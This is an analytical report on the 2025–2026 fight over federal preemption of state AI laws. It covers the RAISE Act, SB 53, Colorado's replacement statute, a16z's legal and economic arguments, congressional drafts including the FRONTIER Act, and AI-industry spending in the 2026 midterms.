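California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds as the amended RAISE Act and requires identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The laws still differ in that California allows 15 days to report an incident and protects whistleblowers, while New York makes large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for its oversight office.

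Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of care and annual impact assessments on companies that built or used high-risk systems. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. It drops the duty of care and the assessments but still requires companies to keep records and make disclosures, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

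| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 53 (California) | Same thresholds as New York | Same framework and report, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
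| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Companies that build or use automated tools for important decisions about people | Disclosures, records and rights for the people affected | $20,000 per violation |

Colorado's law is the most likely of the three to affect an ordinary startup. It could cover a small company that sells software for screening job applicants, even if the company has never trained a large model. Yet Colorado is regulating a use of AI, and a16z says states should police discrimination in hiring. The two laws on model development, which the firm wants Congress to displace, mostly burden companies with revenue above $500 million. By 2026 those companies included some of a16z's own investments, such as OpenAI.

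The firm has a better argument about the future. Other states could set thresholds much lower than the ones New York and California share. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and New York has dropped the cost condition that would have exempted some of them.

### Would a challenge succeed?

Most of the independent lawyers who have examined the question doubt a16z's argument. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "legally meritless" as applied to the best-known state laws. He reads *Ross* as holding that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favours local businesses. He thinks whether the RAISE Act makes people safer is a policy judgment that New York's legislature has already made. He accepts that a law which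 burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would probably fail.

Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, also told Axios in *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the doctrine requires challengers to show discrimination between states. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* agrees that the main AI laws do not discriminate, but notes that they can still be challenged as an undue burden. That seems a fairer reading of *Ross* than Bullock's, since six justices chose to keep Pike balancing, and a challenge may therefore have some merit even if it is weak.

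*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, gives a technical reason to doubt this argument. In the early days of the internet, judges struck down some state laws because website operators could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now identify a user's location and adjust their product for it, so they can obey one state's law without changing the product everywhere. This is persuasive for a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, but not for an open-weight model, which its developer no longer controls once somebody downloads it.

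Some lawyers and policy analysts take the other side. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI is tied to interstate commerce far more closely than pork. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* suggests that some state AI laws may breach the rule against regulating other states, which it traces to several parts of the Constitution. William Jay, the third lawyer on a16z's panel, worried about laws that bar a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed papers in one state. The amended RAISE Act largely avoids this problem because its filing requirement covers only developing, deploying or operating a model in New York. SB 53 is more open to the objection because it isn't expressly limited to California. Even so, Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*,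 which seeks a new legal basis for striking down state laws, acknowledges that *Ross* narrowed the old one.

### What compliance costs

The firm's economic argument holds only if compliance costs small companies proportionately more than large ones and differing state laws cost more than a single national law. Its best-known figures relate only to the first condition. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law, compared with less than 5% for large companies.

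But the GDPR is a single law that replaced differing national laws across the European Union, although national authorities still enforce it. The study therefore doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork. If anything, it suggests that a single continent-wide law can hurt small companies, as a strict federal AI law might. The GDPR also applies to companies of every size that handle personal data, whereas New York and California exempt nearly all small AI developers. A better test would compare startups that sell in one state with similar startups that sell in several states with different rules. RAISE and Colorado's new law do not start until January 2027, so nobody can yet run that test on them.

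Another of the firm's figures is even less useful. Perault and Ramaswamy quote a California estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cost local government agencies in the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is a reason for Californians to hesitate over the bill, but Pike balancing concerns burdens on interstate commerce.

The number of bills is also a poor guide to the burden on developers. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) reports that legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 by March. Most bills never become law, and Bullock argues that the great majority of those that do will impose no meaningful burden.

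In *The Evidence Gap*, a paper the firm published in April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault admit that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. Judges also don't know how large an imbalance is "clearly excessive", such as whether $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit is acceptable but $3 is too much. Ramaswamy and Perault want states to publish an estimate of costs, benefits and alternatives with every AI bill, and to check the results every six to twelve months after it becomes law. Companies could report their costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, and the White House office that reviews federal regulations could also study state laws.

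These are sensible ideas, and Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that better evidence might help some state laws survive. One proposal is lopsided, because the White House office would study only the laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary had flagged as possibly too burdensome. Seven months before the paper, the same two men had written that the costs of many state AI bills "far outweigh local benefits", which they could not have known if the data are missing. The lack of data also hurts challengers most in court, since they must prove that the burden is excessive. The firm has hundreds of startups in its portfolio and could begin to fill the gap by publishing what they spend on compliance.

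### Experiments, floors and narrow preemption

Defenders of state laws usually answer complaints about a patchwork by saying that states are laboratories, where one state can try a rule and the others can learn from it. Perault himself described states this way in February 2025 and suggested that they run "sandboxes", in which companies test products under relaxed rules for a limited time. He wants states to experiment in their traditional areas and leave the regulation of model design to Congress.

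Colorado shows both the value and the limits of the idea. The state passed an ambitious law, heard complaints about it for two years and replaced it without help from Congress. Other states could learn from that. But companies had spent those two years preparing for the original rules, which never took effect, so nobody found out whether they would have reduced discrimination.

Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that nobody can yet correctly divide authority over AI between federal and state governments, just as nobody could have done so for electricity or aviation a few years after the invention of the light bulb or the aeroplane. Cities regulated electric power at first, and states took over much of the work from 1907. After courts struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, which put federal regulators in charge of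 interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it overrode state laws on "rates, routes, or services" but left alone those on matters such as lost luggage and airport zoning.

He nevertheless agrees with a16z that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that, in an ideal world, the federal government would be its main regulator. He also concedes that bad early rules can be hard to remove. He wants Congress to preempt state law one issue at a time, after deciding what federal policy should be, and perhaps for only two years before looking again. He considers a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball a good starting point. It would create federal transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' and, in return, block four kinds of state law for three years, including those on algorithmic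 pricing and discrimination.

Congress could also set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. The firm already accepts something like this for misuse, where federal and state consumer protection laws overlap. For model development, it wants a ceiling, which states may not exceed. A floor would still leave the Seattle startup having to satisfy the strictest state, because its model can be used in any state. A ceiling would solve that problem, but the federal rule would then have to be adequate without stricter state laws to supplement it.

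Bullock's test for a ceiling is that Congress should remove only state laws that match the federal policy replacing them. A federal law on whistleblowers, for example, could displace state whistleblower laws. By that standard, a16z's model facts could replace the short report that New York asks of smaller frontier developers, since the two are nearly identical. The model facts could not justify removing the safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports that New York and California require of the largest companies, because the firm's plan has no equivalent.

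## What Congress, the White House and voters did with preemption

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's programme. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It covered the use of AI as well as its development. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and could still have applied general laws, such as fraud statutes, to people who used AI. The House offered no federal rule on AI in return. It passed the bill on May 22 by one vote.

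Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money and later limited that condition to a new $500 million fund. A state could have kept its AI laws by going without the money.

At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's likeness, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was less complete than the vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he could no longer win.

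Perault had suggested a moratorium in February 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz still defends the idea. McCune and Perault discuss the moratorium's defeat in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a podcast recorded after the White House published its 2026 framework. McCune thinks the moratorium was right but "completely misunderstood", and blames a "meme" that Congress wanted to stop states from passing any AI law. Perault points out that the moratorium exempted general laws, but concedes that the firm's view "is not exactly in line with the moratorium", because the firm would let a state pass a fraud law aimed specifically at AI.

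That is a large concession, and the meme was only a slight exaggeration. The laws states were passing were aimed specifically at AI, and the moratorium would have blocked most of them, including laws on AI use that the firm says should be left to the states.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in the New York Times in June 2025. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he argued, the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to make developers publish how they test their models and how they reduce the risks, and he accepted that such a standard could then override state laws.

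Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, was disappointed by the Senate vote. He argued in his newsletter, The Batch, that lobbyists can most easily push through anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood, because exaggerated claims about its dangers then go unchecked. In his view, a moratorium would have given regulators time to learn the real risks and protected open-source developers in the meantime.

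Colorado's experience partly supports Ng's argument, since the state passed an ambitious law early and replaced it before the law took effect. But his argument justifies a pause only for as long as regulators need to learn, and he did not show that they needed ten years. A ban passed in 2025 would have lasted until 2035. Amodei's objection is stronger because AI changes so quickly.

### The defense bill and the executive order

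In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense authorization bill. Trump urged them to include a single federal standard in that bill or pass it separately. The leaders never published an agreed text, so the public could not tell which state laws it would override or whether any federal rule would replace them. Members of both parties and many state attorneys general objected. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the provision would have to go into another bill. McCune later referred to the episode only as "another conversation about some level of preemption".

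Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11 that told the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some broadband money.

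An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. The Justice Department can sue to block a state law, but it has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. An agency can preempt state law through its own rules only where Congress has given it that power, and it can attach conditions to federal money only if Congress allows them. Trump's order could make states hesitate, but signing it left every state AI law in force.

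The best-known lawsuit over a state AI law came from a company, xAI, which at the end of December 2025 challenged California's AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague. It did not make the dormant Commerce Clause argument that a16z's lawyers favour, so a win for xAI would not show whether that argument works. Perault nevertheless predicts that courts will strike down many of the laws that states hope will set a national standard.

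### The White House framework

In 2026 the White House published short recommendations to Congress, which its officials organised around "four Cs": children, communities, copyright and censorship. Under them, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their zoning laws, which determine where companies may build data centers, and their traditional police powers, meaning general authority over crime, health and safety.

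McCune and Perault were pleased. Perault liked the attention to fraud and the fact that there were almost no rules on development, and he thought the preemption section dealt more with development than with harmful use. He also approved of the proposals for retraining workers and the view that training a model on published work is mostly fair use. McCune gave the president "a lot of credit" and thanked White House advisers, including Sriram Krishnan, who used to work at a16z.

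The framework lacked a safety rule for developers. McCune reports that Democrats in Congress asked for something like the safety plans in California's SB 53. Perault replied that the firm would "strongly oppose" this because it would make it hard for startups to compete. But California's requirement applies only to the largest developers, so it is unclear which startups a similar rule would affect.

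The two men gave other evidence that state bills can do harm. An early draft of a Tennessee bill would have made it a class A felony, the same grade as first-degree murder, to use AI for work that requires a licence, such as law or medicine. Perault said that legislators had since made the bill much better. He also said that one of a16z's companies was not following a bill that would essentially have put it out of business. The second example is more telling because it shows the burden of tracking bills before any of them passes, but Perault named neither the company nor the state.

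McCune also compares AI to finance, where federal and state regulators share the work, and asks whether anyone would abolish the Securities and Exchange Commission and let California set the rules. But finance has a national market because federal agencies license and supervise its companies, and McCune rejects a federal agency that would approve models before release, so the comparison weakens his case.

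Blackburn, who had helped kill the moratorium, now wanted "one federal rulebook for AI". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes her March 2026 discussion draft as an attempt to write Trump's December order into law. That same month, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect the states' power to legislate.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

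On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was the first bipartisan proposal to pair preemption with substantial federal safety rules. The draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate what happens once a company deploys a model.

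*Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains what would happen to particular laws.

| State law | Under the June draft | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | "Federalized" | Safety plans, incident reports, independent audits |
| AB 2013 (California), training data summaries | Overridden | Transparency reports from frontier developers only |
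| SB 942 (California), watermarks on AI-generated media | Partly overridden | Voluntary standards |
| Laws on deployment and use, civil rights, privacy and product liability | Kept | None needed |

Roll Call notes that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Under the bill, New York could no longer have enforced the RAISE Act, but its attorney general could have enforced the federal version.

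The federal rules were similar to the state rules they would have replaced. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office whose budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. The draft was weaker in other ways. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, much longer than New York allows, or 24 hours if somebody's life was in immediate danger. FPF points out that a continuing violation would cost at most $1 million a day, while the state laws set no clear daily limit.

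The draft would have benefited startups because it exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A small Seattle startup that trained a frontier model would not have owed even the short report that New York requires. AB 2013 is also a better example for a16z than the state laws it usually attacks. It regulates development and has no size threshold, so it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as to OpenAI.

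By Bullock's test of matching state and federal rules, the draft passes on frontier safety but fails on watermarks, where a voluntary standard would have replaced a duty. The draft would also have been hard to apply because, as FPF observes, many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

A draft like this one puts a16z's stated positions in conflict. The draft drew the line between development and use that the firm had asked for, but it also included the safety plans that Perault had promised to oppose. He and McCune are wary of audits too. Perault calls a rule licensing if it requires developers to reach a set score on a government test before release, and he thinks even voluntary certification would hurt startups if certified companies received protection from lawsuits. McCune fears that the ten largest labs would write the standards for everyone else. But the audits in the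 June draft would have applied only to large developers, and the auditors would have assessed a company's precautions, which is much less restrictive than licensing each model.

### Opposition and the FRONTIER Act

Few organised groups liked the draft. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists opponents from industry, civil society and labor. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" that turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling. On June 16 more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans among them. The near-even split is good evidence that state politicians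 of both parties dislike losing power to Washington, though legislators have a stake in the outcome.

House Democrats were divided between compromise with Republicans and much broader regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In June, the White House offered to support three federal measures in exchange for preemption, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). They were the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age check and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and faces. Free speech groups objected to the deal. McCune had also suggested the Kids Online Safety Act as a way to win Democratic votes.

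Obernolte and Trahan revised the safety part of their draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires model cards, risk plans, audits and incident reports, tiered by developer size, and sets a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin stresses that the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development and so spares startups.

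The new preemption clause was narrower than the old one, which helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, Capitol Releases reports. But the new clause dropped the three-year limit. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objects that the bill would restrict the states permanently, and that preemption would start at once while the private auditors meant to oversee developers would take years to establish. Congress could easily fix the timing by delaying preemption until the auditors are at work. The missing time limit matters more, because a state that found the federal standard inadequate in 2030 would have to persuade Congress to change it.

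### Money in the midterms

Andreessen and Horowitz promised in 2024 to support politicians who supported Little Tech. In the 2026 midterms they did so through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favours light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Each man gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Although Andreessen and Horowitz lobby for startups, the network's biggest donors also included Anna Brockman and her husband, Greg, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies.

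A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal election records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. Other politicians may still have learned that writing an AI law can bring millions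 of dollars in hostile advertising.

After that the AI networks pulled back from close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

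News reports often combine this spending with the cryptocurrency industry's, which was more than twice as large. AI super PACs of both camps spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto super PACs spent about $170 million, mostly through Fairshake, a network a16z has also funded. The $64 million that failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate was crypto money, unrelated to state AI laws.

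Fairshake's spokesman gave a much more favourable account, saying the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losers. She finds the same pattern for the AI groups, which had no defeats in safe seats but spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates. Donating to a safe candidate earns the goodwill of somebody who will have a vote in Congress, but it does not show that the donor can decide an election. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

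The results show that an association with the AI industry had become a liability for candidates, which makes preemption harder to pass whatever voters think of it. But Public First went too far in calling them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported, which suggests that it was a bad year to be a Republican in a close race. No ballot asked whether Congress should override state AI laws, and a voter who disliked "Data Center Darline" may have been thinking of an electricity bill. The closest thing to a direct vote on AI was 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and voters rejected the data centers in 40 of them. Where to build them, though, is a zoning question, which even the White House would leave to the states.

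### The position in December 2026

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework.

One alternative, the SAFE AI Act, already has a Republican sponsor. Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of it on November 19 with two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.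 For a16z this would be worse than no federal law, because developers would face new federal duties and still have to obey the strictest state.

Trump can veto such a bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. The threat could equally lead to no law, if Democrats refuse to override state laws and Trump refuses to sign a bill that leaves them in place. McCune, who remained optimistic, said he would not be surprised if a federal law took another two years.
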